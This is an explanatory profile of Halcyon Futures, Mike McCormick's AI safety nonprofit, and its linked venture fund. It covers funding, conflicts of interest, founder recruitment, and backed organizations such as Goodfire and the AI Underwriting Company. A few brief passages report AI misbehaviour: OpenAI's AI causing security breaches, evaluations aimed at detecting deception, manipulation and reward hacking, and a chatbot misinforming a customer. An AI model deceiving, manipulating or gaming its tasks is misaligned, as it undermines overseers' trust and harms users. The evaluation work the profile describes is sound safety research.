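# Mike McCormick and Halcyon Futures: starting new AI safety organizations

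## What is Halcyon, and why is it both a nonprofit and a venture fund?

Halcyon is a small San Francisco organization that helps experienced leaders start or join organizations working on AI safety, security and resilience. Mike McCormick, a former venture capitalist, founded it in 2023. It has two parts. Halcyon Futures is a nonprofit that makes grants, advises people on changing careers, holds retreats and helps new organizations form. Halcyon Ventures is a venture fund that McCormick added about two years later to buy shares in young companies.

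AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Much of it is technical research on AI models, but it also includes work such as screening orders for synthetic DNA to stop anyone from using a model's advice to make a virus. Most of what Halcyon Futures does is field-building, which means increasing the people, organizations and money working on a problem rather than working on it directly. One form of field-building is incubation, which means helping to start an organization by providing money, introductions, advice or a co-founder before or while it forms.

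A venture fund pools money from investors, called limited partners, and buys shares in young companies in the hope of a return. A general partner picks the companies and normally keeps a share of any profit.

Most of the public information about how Halcyon works comes from McCormick himself, in a 103-minute interview on The Delphi Podcast released on 9 October 2025 (Shaughnessy, 2025, *Mike McCormick*). The host, Tommy Shaughnessy, is a fellow investor and a founding partner of Delphi Ventures. The conversation was friendly. Shaughnessy began by telling McCormick that he had changed his mind on several things, and he did not challenge Halcyon's figures. The software-generated transcript garbles names (the venture firm a16z appears as "A6C"). McCormick gave the interview soon after the fund started, so his figures for the fund are early ones.

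The name can also cause confusion because several unrelated organizations share it. One Halcyon sells anti-ransomware software, and Lennon covered its Series C funding round for SecurityWeek. Another runs an AI platform for the energy industry, and the law firm Fenwick represented it in a $21 million round. A third, the accelerator of Halcyon House, closed a $5 million pilot fund in February 2022. Halcyon Venture Partners, whose name is very similar to that of McCormick's fund, spun off from that accelerator and invests in climate, health and "EquityTech" startups, according to its entry in the startup directory ONE.

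### McCormick's route out of venture capital

McCormick went to school in Washington, DC, expecting to work in policy, but found startups more fun. He moved to San Francisco, worked on a couple of startups around 2011 and 2012, and then founded a small venture firm to be involved in a dozen or more companies at once. He ran it for two or three years before joining a much larger firm, GreatPoint Ventures (GPV). The Network's *Mike Mccormick*, an unofficial online profile, dates his partnership there to 2017–2022 and credits him with leading an investment in Sirona Medical, which makes software for radiologists. MATS's *Mike McCormick*, a short biography from a program that trains AI safety researchers, lists GPV's size as more than $1 billion, while McCormick's own profile text, reproduced in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*, gives $1.5 billion.

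In 2022 he had to choose between leaving GPV and committing to it for the long term, with a senior managing role ahead of him. He had been thinking about AI since 2016 or 2017, and had come to think that people might build AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he takes to mean AI that can do most economically valuable work) within his lifetime, and that nothing in history would compare with it. He remembers that Silicon Valley was then interested in AI mostly for better business software or better radiology. COVID made him take the idea of AGI more seriously. He told The Delphi Podcast that people assume the near future will look like the present, and that the pandemic showed him how fast that assumption can fail.

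His other reasons had to do with working in venture capital. Every deal at GPV had to pass an investment committee, and he said that winning over the committee was about 80 percent of the work, while winning over the company's chief executive was the other 20. GPV did invest in AI, but unusual ideas were harder to get approved, and he thought a few of his own proposals had probably met resistance. He also would have been the most junior partner, and he wanted something of his own to shape.

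The best explanation for Halcyon's later design is that an investment can help only a company. It cannot change a law, pay for research that will never become a product, or keep a nonprofit running. McCormick wanted to do all of those things, and he described a fund as a "really narrow tool".

After leaving, he made grants in AI safety, AI security and biosecurity, and that work grew into Halcyon. This probably explains why sources give different founding dates. The Network lists him as running Halcyon from 2022, and Granted AI, a grants directory, dates Halcyon's work from the same year. McCormick's own profile text gives 2023, which is also the first year with tax data. Most likely, he began making grants in 2022 and set up the organization in 2023. The Network also lists him as receiving a grant in 2023–24, from a funder it does not name, to explore new models of entrepreneurial philanthropy.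 If so, Halcyon may itself have started with the kind of help it now gives others.

### What each body does

Halcyon Futures is a home for established leaders from business, technology and public policy, according to its mission statement, as reproduced by the nonprofit tax data site Lucidodata. It helps them found new projects or take senior jobs at existing organizations. It offers career transition grants, which let people leave a job and take time to work out what to do next in AI safety. It also offers retreats, introductions to possible co-founders and funders, and, according to Granted AI, operational support and board seats. McCormick starts by looking for talented leaders because he thinks they bring the money and staff with them. They may go on to build a company, a research nonprofit, a policy group or a communications effort.

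The work falls into three areas, according to MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*: AI safety and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), biosecurity, and the cybersecurity of AI systems and critical infrastructure. Some of the biosecurity work, such as better protective equipment and far-ultraviolet light for disinfecting air, would be useful even in a pandemic unrelated to AI.

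Halcyon Ventures invests only in companies, usually in their first or second round of funding. In October 2025 McCormick described it as a recent addition, and The Network dates it to 2025. He estimated that about a third of its investments up to then, or "maybe a quarter", had come through the nonprofit's work with founders. His main example of these is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The rest were startups raising money for something he thought important.

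The fund is not clearly separated from what came before it. The Network lists the fund's investments together with "previous investments" and doesn't say whose money paid for the earlier ones.

### Money, decisions and staff

The nonprofit is funded by donors who, McCormick said, know they will not get a return. He did not name them. In 2024 it took in $2,116,383 and spent $1,706,677, according to Grantable's *Halcyon Futures Inc*, a summary of its tax filings. Lucidodata lists the same totals, rounded. Its total assets were about $3.3 million, enough for roughly two years at that rate of spending.

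Grantable lists 2023 revenue of $3,567,280, which would mean a drop of about 41 percent in 2024, but Lucidodata lists a drop of only 1 percent. Only the filings themselves can show which is right, and therefore whether donors' support shrank after the first year.

Grantable lists three Halcyon grants for 2024, totaling $185,000, or about 11 percent of the year's expenses. Center for New Data received $100,000, Clarity AI Research $65,000 and Manifold for Charity $20,000. The list contains no individuals, so career transition grants may be recorded elsewhere in the accounts. Still, the small share fits McCormick's remark that most of the people Halcyon works with never received a grant, since many were already well off and came for the network.

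The fund raises its capital from limited partners who hope for a return. McCormick called all of them "super mission aligned" but did not name them or give the fund's size.

Asymmetric Security, a British cybersecurity company, almost certainly raised the $4.2 million "pre-seed" round of January 2026 that one record in Founder Lodge, a database of startup funding, attributes to Halcyon Futures. Founder Lodge's investor profile, also titled *Halcyon Futures*, lists the round as Asymmetric's, with Halcyon among the investors. Tech.eu (2026) and Startup Intros' *Halcyon Ventures* (2026) also attribute the round to Asymmetric, and both name Halcyon's fund, not the nonprofit, as the investor. Halcyon's share of the $4.2 million total is not public.

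As the fund's sole general partner, McCormick alone decides what it invests in. After years of persuading an investment committee, he enjoys not having one, and he joked about being "a benevolent dictator". The drawback, he added, is that everything depends on him. When he is unsure about a deal, he consults an advisory board. He said its members include someone who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, someone who runs cybersecurity at Google DeepMind, founders of the UK's AI Safety Institute, and a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Kidd, who runs fellowship programs for AI safety researchers, lists himself as an adviser to Halcyon Futures.

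These advisers are well placed to say whether a security product works, but nothing McCormick said suggests that they can block a deal. Some also work for companies that may buy what the fund's startups sell, so an adviser could end up evaluating a startup that sells to their own employer.

On paper, the nonprofit has a more conventional structure. Its 2024 tax data list McCormick as chief executive, a full-time head of operations, and two unpaid people who each work one hour a week, Max Henderson as secretary and Kellie Liket as a director.

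Halcyon had three or four people in October 2025. In the interview, McCormick counted "me and two others" and then said that he had three employees. At least one person works across both the nonprofit and the fund. Ross Matican, who came from the venture firm Bessemer Venture Partners, has the title "Investor & Grantmaker" at MATS, where he and McCormick mentor fellows.

### The conflict of interest

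Donors to the nonprofit get no financial return. The nonprofit spends their money on getting to know researchers, lawmakers, security chiefs at big companies and, above all, people who may be about to found an organization. Some of them start companies, and by then McCormick may have known them for more than a year. He wants Halcyon to be their first investor. If a company does well, the profit goes to the fund's limited partners and, under the usual venture terms, to McCormick, who is the fund's general partner and also runs the nonprofit. He did not say what his own terms are.

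McCormick is open about how the nonprofit helps the fund. When Shaughnessy remarked that most people start the fund first and the nonprofit later, McCormick compared the nonprofit to the fund's "platform team", the staff at a venture firm who help its companies find customers, recruits and contacts. He said the fund "really benefits from that." Taken literally, the comparison is uncomfortable, because a venture firm ordinarily pays for its platform team out of the fees it charges investors. At Halcyon, donors paid for two years of the same work before the fund used it.

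The overlap continues in Halcyon's work with MATS. For fellows interested in field-building, Halcyon's priority is a project to go through the thousands of people in its contact database and identify who might suit its portfolio companies. Filling jobs at AI safety companies is a reasonable goal for a charity, and it also makes those companies more valuable to their shareholders.

This arrangement can bias decisions even if everyone acts in good faith. A nonprofit with a fund attached has a reason to prefer someone who will start a company over someone who would do more good in government. Founders who have lived on a Halcyon grant may also find it awkward to refuse its investment or bargain hard over the share price.

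McCormick's case for having both a nonprofit and a fund follows from his complaint about GPV. Much of the work he wants done is research, policy and communications that will never make money, so a fund alone would leave it undone. He thinks other parts of the problem will produce big companies, and he wants those companies to have an investor who shares their purpose. He told The Delphi Podcast that he does not much care whether a person starts a company, as long as the project is ambitious and makes the world more secure.

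The record gives him some support. The nonprofit came first, and between two-thirds and three-quarters of the fund's early deals did not come through it. But that proportion measures how much the fund depends on the nonprofit for deals. To test the worry, we would need to know what share of the nonprofit's grantees and advisees ended up with the fund as a shareholder, before and after 2025, and McCormick did not give that figure.

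One standard way to manage such a conflict is to have directors with no stake in the fund approve any grant to a person the fund might later back. Another is to split shared staff costs between the two organizations by a written rule. McCormick mentioned no such arrangement in the interview, and Shaughnessy did not ask about one. None appears in the summaries of the tax filings or in Halcyon's material at MATS either. The closest thing to an outside check in these sources is the presence of two unpaid people on the nonprofit's filing.

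McCormick looks for such checks in the companies he backs. He likes founders who are willing to appoint independent directors or to make their company a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits it to a social purpose alongside profit. In October 2025 he said that Halcyon would soon release a study of how companies can use these mechanisms to keep to their mission as they grow.

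## Why does McCormick recruit established leaders, and how does Halcyon bring them into AI safety?

McCormick told The Delphi Podcast that his reason for starting Halcyon was "much more about talent than money". He thinks any big problem, whether climate change, education or AI, needs some of the world's most talented people working on it. They will need money and staff, but people who have already built a company are usually good at fundraising and hiring. So Halcyon looks for leaders first and expects the money and staff to follow. McCormick uses "leaders" to mean people who have founded big companies, run big teams at large ones, or held very senior jobs in government or universities.

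Kidd, who helps run the research training program MATS, makes a related argument in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). He writes that applications to mentor at MATS grow 1.5-fold a year and applications from would-be researchers grow even faster, while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold. He concludes that the field is short of training programs and of founders who could employ those people. He attributes the problem partly to temperament, since the people who worry most about an AI catastrophe tend to be skeptical, cautious and fond of theory, traits that don't help much in winning over venture capitalists or shipping a product. If he is right, AI safety will not produce enough founders by itself and has to bring them in from outside, as Halcyon tries to do. Kidd warns that his post contains "a lot of hot takes" and that, as a founder, he has a conflict of interest.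 He also advises Halcyon and puts it first in his list of incubators, so his support for it is not independent.

Some readers objected in the comments. One argued that the best AI safety organizations came from people who also wrote a great deal and worked out their own view of the problem. Safety organizations often can't learn from customers whether their work is useful, as ordinary startups can, so their founders have to be able to judge that themselves. The reader expected that founders who couldn't would mostly end up selling big AI companies practice tasks for training AI models, and would probably make things worse. Kidd replied that he knew of only two such companies, compared with about 150 organizations that promote AI safety. The reader answered that the business had only recently become profitable and that many more would follow.

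That objection addresses the weakest part of McCormick's theory. A record of building companies is good evidence that someone can raise money and hire, but not much evidence that they can pick the right safety problem. McCormick says he has no AI PhD and relies on technical advisers, and Halcyon's retreats introduce newcomers to leading researchers. The advisers and retreats should help, but they don't replace the long engagement with the subject that the critic had in mind.

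### Why experienced people drift away

McCormick said that for several years most people in AI safety came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and the overlapping rationalist community in Berkeley. He has friends there and did not mean this as criticism. But he described a 40-year-old who has started and run a big company going to an AI safety conference where everyone seems to be 23 and "a little quirky". The visitor sees no peers, isn't sure what to make of it, and drifts away.

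McCormick thinks peers matter so much because people copy those they respect, an idea he took from René Girard. Girard, a French theorist whose work the investor Peter Thiel popularized in Silicon Valley, held that people learn what to want by imitating others. Hardly anyone wants to be the "first weirdo to jump in the pool", as McCormick put it, so Halcyon introduces newcomers to people such as a founder who sold a company to Google for half a billion dollars, a partner at a top venture firm, or a billionaire who has become a major donor to the field. He thinks these introductions are probably the most important thing Halcyon offers, ahead of its grants.

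Interviews with people trying to make the move support part of his account. Thirteen people with an average of 15 years' experience, in fields such as technology, policy, law and consulting, told interviewers that entering AI safety was the most complicated career change they had attempted. The culture was one obstacle. Five people on the hiring side independently described testing candidates' values by asking which events they had been to, which programs they had done and which terms they knew. People already in the community can answer these questions easily, but an outsider with 20 years of relevant work may not be able to.

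Yet many of the people interviewed had not drifted away. Most reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses and fellowships, and their main trouble was getting hired. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. One organization received 670 applications for a single post. Seven of those trying to move reached a point where they felt they could not continue. Meeting peers would do little about an eight-month hiring process. Founding an organization is one way around it, and five had begun building something of their own.

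We can't tell from these interviews how many people leave for the reason McCormick gives, because most of the career changers came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject. Someone who went to one conference and never came back was unlikely to be among them. One employer's experience bears directly on his theory. Candidates with impressive résumés in operations did surprisingly badly in its work trials, while a candidate with a less obviously suitable background did very well. This is a single case, but it is a reason to test people as well as read their résumés.

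### From first contact to investment

Halcyon has advised more than 100 people on moving into AI safety, according to Granted AI. Some are still running a company when they arrive and don't yet know whether they want to start another one, start a nonprofit or, in McCormick's words, "sit in a cave and meditate on this for a few months". Halcyon's early conversations with them are about that choice. If money is keeping someone in their job, Halcyon may offer a career transition grant, but most people it works with never get one.

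Through retreats and introductions, Halcyon then helps newcomers meet researchers, possible co-founders and donors, and hear about problems they might work on. One retreat brought together about 20 leaders from AI and AI security. McCormick expects some newcomers to find their project at this stage rather than arrive with one. Eric Ho, for example, used a Halcyon grant to leave the company he was running, and only afterwards came across the research area in which he co-founded Goodfire.

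Once a person has chosen a project, Halcyon may help them set up the organization and provide its first funding, as a grant to a nonprofit or an investment in a company. Halcyon has no fixed timetable for this. McCormick cannot ask every founder to wait a year while he gets to know them, because by then a good company will be raising its next round.

Most of the fund's early investments went to companies whose founders were already raising money. Many people therefore start AI safety companies without Halcyon's retreats or career advice. These founders may be younger than the leaders McCormick has in mind, or senior people may need less of a push than he thinks. Knowing how experienced the founders were would help decide between these explanations, but McCormick did not say.

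The route also depends heavily on whom McCormick and his colleagues know. One of the experienced people interviewed, who successfully moved into AI safety, said that career transition grants from other funders can be hard to find and understand from outside. Halcyon's personal approach spares a successful founder that confusion, but it does much less for an equally able person who has never met anyone in the network.

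### How McCormick chooses founders

McCormick first looks for what investors call founder-market fit, a special reason why this person should be the one to carry out this idea. He reckons that if an idea is good, about 25 other people have had it too. He gave the example of computing centers secure enough to keep out a hostile government's hackers. A 25-year-old former Google product manager had less chance of persuading him than someone who had spent 20 years in US intelligence protecting critical infrastructure. His preference for experience is most convincing in this case, because the founder would be selling almost the same work the intelligence veteran had already done.

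His other main test is motive. He wants founders who see the work as their calling, but he admits this is hard to check because good founders learn what an investor cares about and describe their company to match. He is even a little reluctant to discuss his thesis in public, in case founders repeat it back to him. So he looks for people who have already given up a lot for the mission, such as an easy path to money and prestige. He took a large pay cut himself. Shaughnessy liked this test because an investor can verify what a founder gave up.

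But the test is least reliable for the people Halcyon most wants to recruit. Many of them are already rich, so giving up a salary is a much smaller sacrifice for them than for a 30-year-old with a mortgage. A transition grant makes the sacrifice smaller still. And if Halcyon makes AI safety something that admired founders do, joining will bring prestige, and quitting a good job to join will be weaker evidence of a person's motives.

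When Shaughnessy asked how he spots a founder who looks right but isn't, McCormick said a lot of the time "it's just like the vibe". He called this unscientific and "maybe even unfair". Constant name-dropping puts him off, as do founders who are always selling and never seem to be exploring the idea with him. One founder told him every week for about six weeks that the funding round would close the following week.

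That last example is better evidence than a vibe, because the founder repeatedly said something that turned out to be false. The other examples are riskier to rely on. McCormick counts visible insecurity as a bad sign, but a first-time founder may simply be nervous, and someone from the army or a ministry may not know how people in San Francisco talk to investors. Judging by feel tends to favor people who resemble those already in the group, and Halcyon chooses its group so that members will see each other as peers. McCormick also doesn't need a colleague to agree with his impression before he acts on it.

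### What a founder's governance choices reveal

McCormick's third sign of a good founder is openness to becoming a public benefit corporation or appointing independent directors. He doesn't insist on either, and is happy if a founder is at least "very curious" about these options. As of December 2026, Halcyon does not appear to have published the governance study he promised in October 2025.

Other research gives reasons for doubt. A signal of commitment is useful only if people who are faking lose something by sending it. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, examined all public benefit corporations in Delaware, the state whose law governs most big American startups, and found that they raise venture capital at twice the rate of traditional corporations. Part of the reason is that some investors want a social benefit as well as a return. Investment in these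 companies rises when venture firms raise funds with a social purpose, and falls after states restrict that kind of investing. So public benefit status may help mission-minded founders and investors find each other, which would suit Halcyon. But the prospect of raising more money also gives founders who care only about money a reason to adopt it.

Once a company has the status, the law does little to hold it to its mission. Variant's *AI Governance*, written from an investor's point of view, explains that the public has no right to sue and that Delaware courts check only whether directors considered the public benefit. Many companies also describe their mission too vaguely to enforce. The food company Vital Farms, for example, lists "bringing joy to our customers" as a public benefit. ECGI's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* argues instead that special legal forms give directors protection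 they don't need. Courts generally defer to directors' business decisions, so the directors of an ordinary company can usually defend spending on safety as good for its long-term value.

Directors with real power are a stronger tool. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026) describes how OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints every director of the business and can block its decisions on safety and security grounds. But directors who guard a mission can also clash with a company's owners, as when the independent board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's fought its parent company, Unilever, over the ice cream maker's social mission. A startup that adds one sympathetic independent director takes on little of that risk but also gets little protection, because the other directors can outvote that one.

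### How MATS and Catalyze find people

MATS, by contrast, takes people with research ability, many of them early in their careers, and pairs them with experienced mentors. According to Kidd, it accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 but only 4.3 percent in summer 2025, or about 7 percent of those who completed every stage. He says the technical ability of those it accepts has consistently risen. The critic in his comments thinks the typical participant has got worse, with better machine learning skills but a weaker grasp of why AI might be dangerous. MATS rejects most applicants, so it is not limited by a shortage of them.

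Kidd's career is a small counterexample to McCormick's theory. He was a quantum physicist who almost didn't finish his PhD, according to BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. He went from academia to leading one of the field's largest training programs without first running a big company.

Catalyze Impact also looks for founders, but through open applications. Its pilot program in London, in the winter of 2024–25, accepted founders from anywhere in the world and produced 11 organizations, some of which soon received their first funding. They sought from $50,000, the low end of a request to study how AI agents behave over days or weeks, to $2 million for tamper-proof boxes for AI hardware. Seven of the first ten organizations on its list have a single founder, although the program also tries to match co-founders. Several of the founders are experienced. For example, the founder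 of Luthien, which builds tools to keep untrustworthy AI models under control, spent more than a decade as a machine learning engineer. Open applications can evidently attract senior engineers, but McCormick is looking for people who have already proven themselves as chief executives.

People who lead AI safety organizations agree with McCormick that the field is short of talent. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports that attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, broadly agreed in their written memos that talent is now a tighter limit than funding. When asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, the survey's 59 respondents favored advocacy, policy and governance, and relations between the US and China. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research. This supports McCormick's case for recruiting established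 leaders, because a former senior official is likely to be more useful in those areas than a new graduate.

However, a talent shortage could as easily be a shortage of researchers or managers as of founders. One respondent gave the clearest support for Halcyon's approach. They wanted much more effort to go into experienced people who can start and lead organizations, and complained that most fellowships act as internship programs for the AI companies. Commenters also objected to the choice of guests. One guessed that the guests' circle represents about 30 percent of thinking on AI safety and existential risk.

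Halcyon also works with people who aren't established leaders. Through MATS, it takes on fellows in the San Francisco Bay Area to build products in AI safety, biosecurity or cybersecurity. Fellows need strong technical skills, knowledge of one of those fields and some experience of working on a usable product, but they don't need leadership experience. They choose their own projects and can arrive with rough ideas, but Halcyon expects them to build something.

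Halcyon wants fellows with at least five years' experience in areas such as recruiting or business operations, and their first priority would be to match people in its contact database with jobs. This fits awkwardly with McCormick's assumption that proven leaders are good at finding their own staff. If they were as good at it as he assumes, Halcyon would not need to put this project first.

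## Which organizations has Halcyon backed, and how much did it contribute to them?

The two companies McCormick describes most fully are Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, and the AI Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Halcyon gave each founder a grant before the company existed and later invested in the company. More than a dozen other organizations reportedly have some link to Halcyon, but most of these reports come from directories and databases, which often give conflicting accounts of what Halcyon did.

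### Goodfire

Eric Ho was running RippleMatch, a recruiting company, when he began to worry about what AGI would do to society. McCormick told The Delphi Podcast that he offered career transition grants to Ho and RippleMatch's head of AI, and asked Ho whether he would quit if he got one. Ho said yes, talked to his board and left. Halcyon then introduced the two to leading AI researchers at a retreat, where they came across mechanistic interpretability, the field they would work in.

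Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how an AI model gets from a question to an answer. A language model contains a huge number of simple units called neurons, and each one produces a number as the model works. These numbers have no labels, so researchers feed the model many texts, record which neurons become active, and look for patterns that go with a particular idea. Then they test their guess by strengthening or weakening a pattern and checking whether the answer changes as they expected.

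McCormick gave the example of a model that recommends pizza for dinner instead of hamburgers. An interpretability researcher wants to know which neurons led to that answer. The same question matters much more when a user asks how to build a bioweapon. McCormick hopes researchers will learn to change these neural patterns as well as read them, which he compared to brain surgery. A model would then be less likely to give dangerous answers.

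Halcyon invested in Goodfire's seed round. Less than a year after the company's founding, Menlo Ventures led a $50 million Series A that Anthropic joined, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026, B Capital led a $150 million Series B at a $1.25 billion valuation. Startup Intros (2026) puts Goodfire's total funding at $207 million over three rounds, which leaves about $7 million for the seed round.

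Goodfire did not name Halcyon in its announcements of the two larger rounds, though it mentioned other, unnamed investors in both. McCormick counts Goodfire among the fund's investments, but the seed round probably came before the fund opened, so it is unclear whose money Halcyon used. He did not say how much Halcyon invested.

Goodfire sells a platform for examining a model, changing its behavior and monitoring it in use. Its partners include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Goodfire reports in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* that it used interpretability in training to halve a language model's hallucinations, or made-up false statements. It also examined a biological model built by the company Prima Mente and found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Both results are useful, but neither is direct evidence that Goodfire can stop an advanced model from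 causing serious harm.

In October 2026, Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata published a 26,000-word essay arguing that AI models are easier to understand than most researchers believe. The usual view is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to say what it does. Cammarata returned to an early image-recognition model in which one neuron responded to both cars and cats. He concluded that it was detecting a V shape common to both.

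Some researchers called the essay a historic advance, but others were unconvinced, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field.

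In a more technical post on language models, Goodfire also reported that switching off the weakest 92 percent of a model's neuron activations raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work but pointed out that nobody outside the big AI companies knows whether the methods apply to their unpublished model designs. The writer also noted that interpretability was originally meant partly to anticipate harmful behavior in unfamiliar situations. A small rise in average error doesn't show that the methods can do this, because a rare but dangerous behavior could depend on activations that hardly matter for ordinary text. Goodfire does not appear to have replied publicly to either set of criticisms.

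OpenAI nevertheless considered buying the company, at a price at least four times Goodfire's February valuation, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI's staff spent the summer of 2026 trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

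On November 16 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would work inside the company to evaluate its safeguards, monitoring and models' alignment. This is the clearest safety use of Goodfire's skills so far, but it creates a conflict of interest. A company that might sell itself to OpenAI has a reason not to embarrass it, and Goodfire's investors include Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

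By McCormick's account, Halcyon's grants came when Goodfire's founders were deciding what to do, and its retreat led them to their subject. If so, Halcyon contributed a lot for little money. But Ho was already worried about AI and knew investors. Work-Bench, a venture firm that backed Goodfire's seed round, had known him for more than eight years and had invested in RippleMatch. Another investor, South Park Commons, housed the young company for months. Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had led a research team at Google DeepMind and knew the field well. Ho might have left RippleMatch without a grant, though perhaps later or to do something else. McCormick's story makes it plausible that Halcyon changed what Ho did, but Ho's own account would be better evidence.

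### The AI Underwriting Company

Halcyon also made a career transition grant to Rune Kvist (spelled "Runa Cavist" in the podcast transcript). He had been experimenting with insurance while deciding what to do next, and founded the AI Underwriting Company to insure AI agents and set standards for them. Halcyon helped start the company and invested in it. McCormick said the investor Nat Friedman and the venture firm Emergence also backed it.

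The company's customers are startups that sell AI agents to large corporations, which may hesitate to buy them because they could be liable for the agents' mistakes. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about discounted fares. Under Kvist's plan, the startup sells its agent together with an insurance policy, so the corporation takes on less risk. McCormick said the company works with big insurers, but he gave no figures for policies sold or claims paid.

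Insurers can reward safety by charging less to cover safer agents. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $1 million loss. The insurer will pay an average of $20,000 a year, and it will charge more than that to cover its costs and make a profit. If a safeguard cuts the chance to 1 percent, the average payment falls to $10,000, and the insurer can lower the premium by about $10,000. The startup then saves money if the safeguard costs less per year than the drop in the premium. An insurer can also refuse to cover an agent that doesn't meet its standard.

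For this to work, the insurer has to know how likely a loss is. Car insurers can study millions of accidents, but AI agents are new, and a developer can replace the underlying model every few months, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to this year's risk. The insurer must rely on tests instead, and if a test is poor, it could give a discount for a safeguard that does nothing. The best evidence for the AI Underwriting Company's approach would be a comparison showing that agents meeting its standard cause fewer losses than similar agents that don't. The company does not appear to have published one.

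Insurers played a smaller part in the spread of seat belts than McCormick suggested on The Delphi Podcast, where he said carmakers left out the belts for a long time until the insurance industry insisted on them. Some American carmakers sold seat belts as an option in the 1950s, and Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959. The federal government made belts standard in new American cars, through a safety law that Congress passed in 1966 and a rule that took effect in 1968. Most people still didn't wear them until after states began to require it, starting with New York in 1984.

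Insurers did help by founding the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and its crash tests later pushed carmakers to do more than the law required. When the Reagan administration dropped a rule requiring automatic seat belts or airbags, the insurer State Farm challenged the decision and won in the Supreme Court in 1983. The comparison supports using insurance alongside regulation, but it only weakly supports McCormick's hope that markets can supply the incentive by themselves. Insurers had decades to demand seat belts, and carmakers installed them in every car only when the law required it.

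Insurance is also least useful for the disasters that worry McCormick most. A policy pays only up to a limit. If the limit is $10 million and an agent contributes to a pandemic that costs trillions, the premium reflects at most $10 million of the harm, and the startup has no financial reason to prevent the rest. Insurance also doesn't affect terrorists who download a model, since they will not buy a policy. Many agents run on the same few models, so one flaw could produce claims from hundreds of customers at once and bankrupt the insurer.

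Even for ordinary accidents, insurance could reduce the harm or increase it. McCormick said that packaging insurance with an agent makes the agent much easier to sell. Corporations will use safer agents if the standard is strict, but if it is lax, they will just use more agents, with someone else paying for the damage.

### The nonprofits

Transluce is a nonprofit lab that investigates how AI models behave and builds tools for doing so. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory for people starting AI safety organizations, credits Halcyon with helping to launch Transluce. In November 2026 Transluce became another of OpenAI's four outside assessors. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI checking how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating on the task).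 Transluce intends to share its conclusions with both OpenAI and the public. The pilot had not had time to finish by early December.

Fathom is an AI governance nonprofit. It promotes a system in which governments would authorize independent organizations to check whether AI products are safe. This is close to what the AI Underwriting Company wants to do with standards, but it gives the state a role that a private insurer can't fill.

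Granted AI lists Transluce and Fathom among the companies in Halcyon's venture fund. That is almost certainly a mistake, because both are nonprofits and have no shares to sell. Halcyon Futures more likely helped them with grants, introductions or advice. Its 2024 tax data lists grants to three other organizations, so any grant to Transluce or Fathom probably came in another year.

### The companies

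Asymmetric Security has the best-documented link to the fund. Halcyon invested in the company's January 2026 round but did not lead it, and the other backers included Matt Clifford and Geoff Ralston, according to Startup Intros.

Granted AI also lists Andon Labs and Archia as fund investments. Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run small businesses, such as a vending machine, to see what goes wrong over weeks of work. Granted AI doesn't say what Archia does or give the amount of either investment.

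It isn't clear whether Halcyon invested in another five companies, because The Network does not separate the fund's investments from earlier ones. Gray Swan and Haize Labs test AI models for weaknesses by attacking them. Softmax does research on alignment. Lucid Computing develops ways to verify where AI chips are and how their owners use them. Musubi makes software that helps online platforms catch fraud and abuse, and its work has the weakest connection to catastrophic risk of the five.

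The startup database Fundable lists Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company, as a Halcyon Futures investment. The company fits Halcyon's interests, but the listing needs confirmation because Fundable also describes Halcyon, a nonprofit, as a venture capital firm based in Santa Monica.

Halcyon may have backed Theorem, which uses AI to prove that software works as intended. Startup Intros lists Theorem's $6 million seed round of January 2026 under Halcyon Venture Partners, the unrelated climate and health investor. The listing is probably a mix-up of the two names, since Theorem is a much more natural investment for McCormick's fund, which had joined Asymmetric's round a week earlier. The investment should not count toward Halcyon's record until Theorem or one of the two firms confirms it.

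McCormick also mentioned a company that plans to build enormous computing centers with military-grade security. He said well-known venture firms had invested in it, but he did not name it because it was still working in secret.

### What the totals measure

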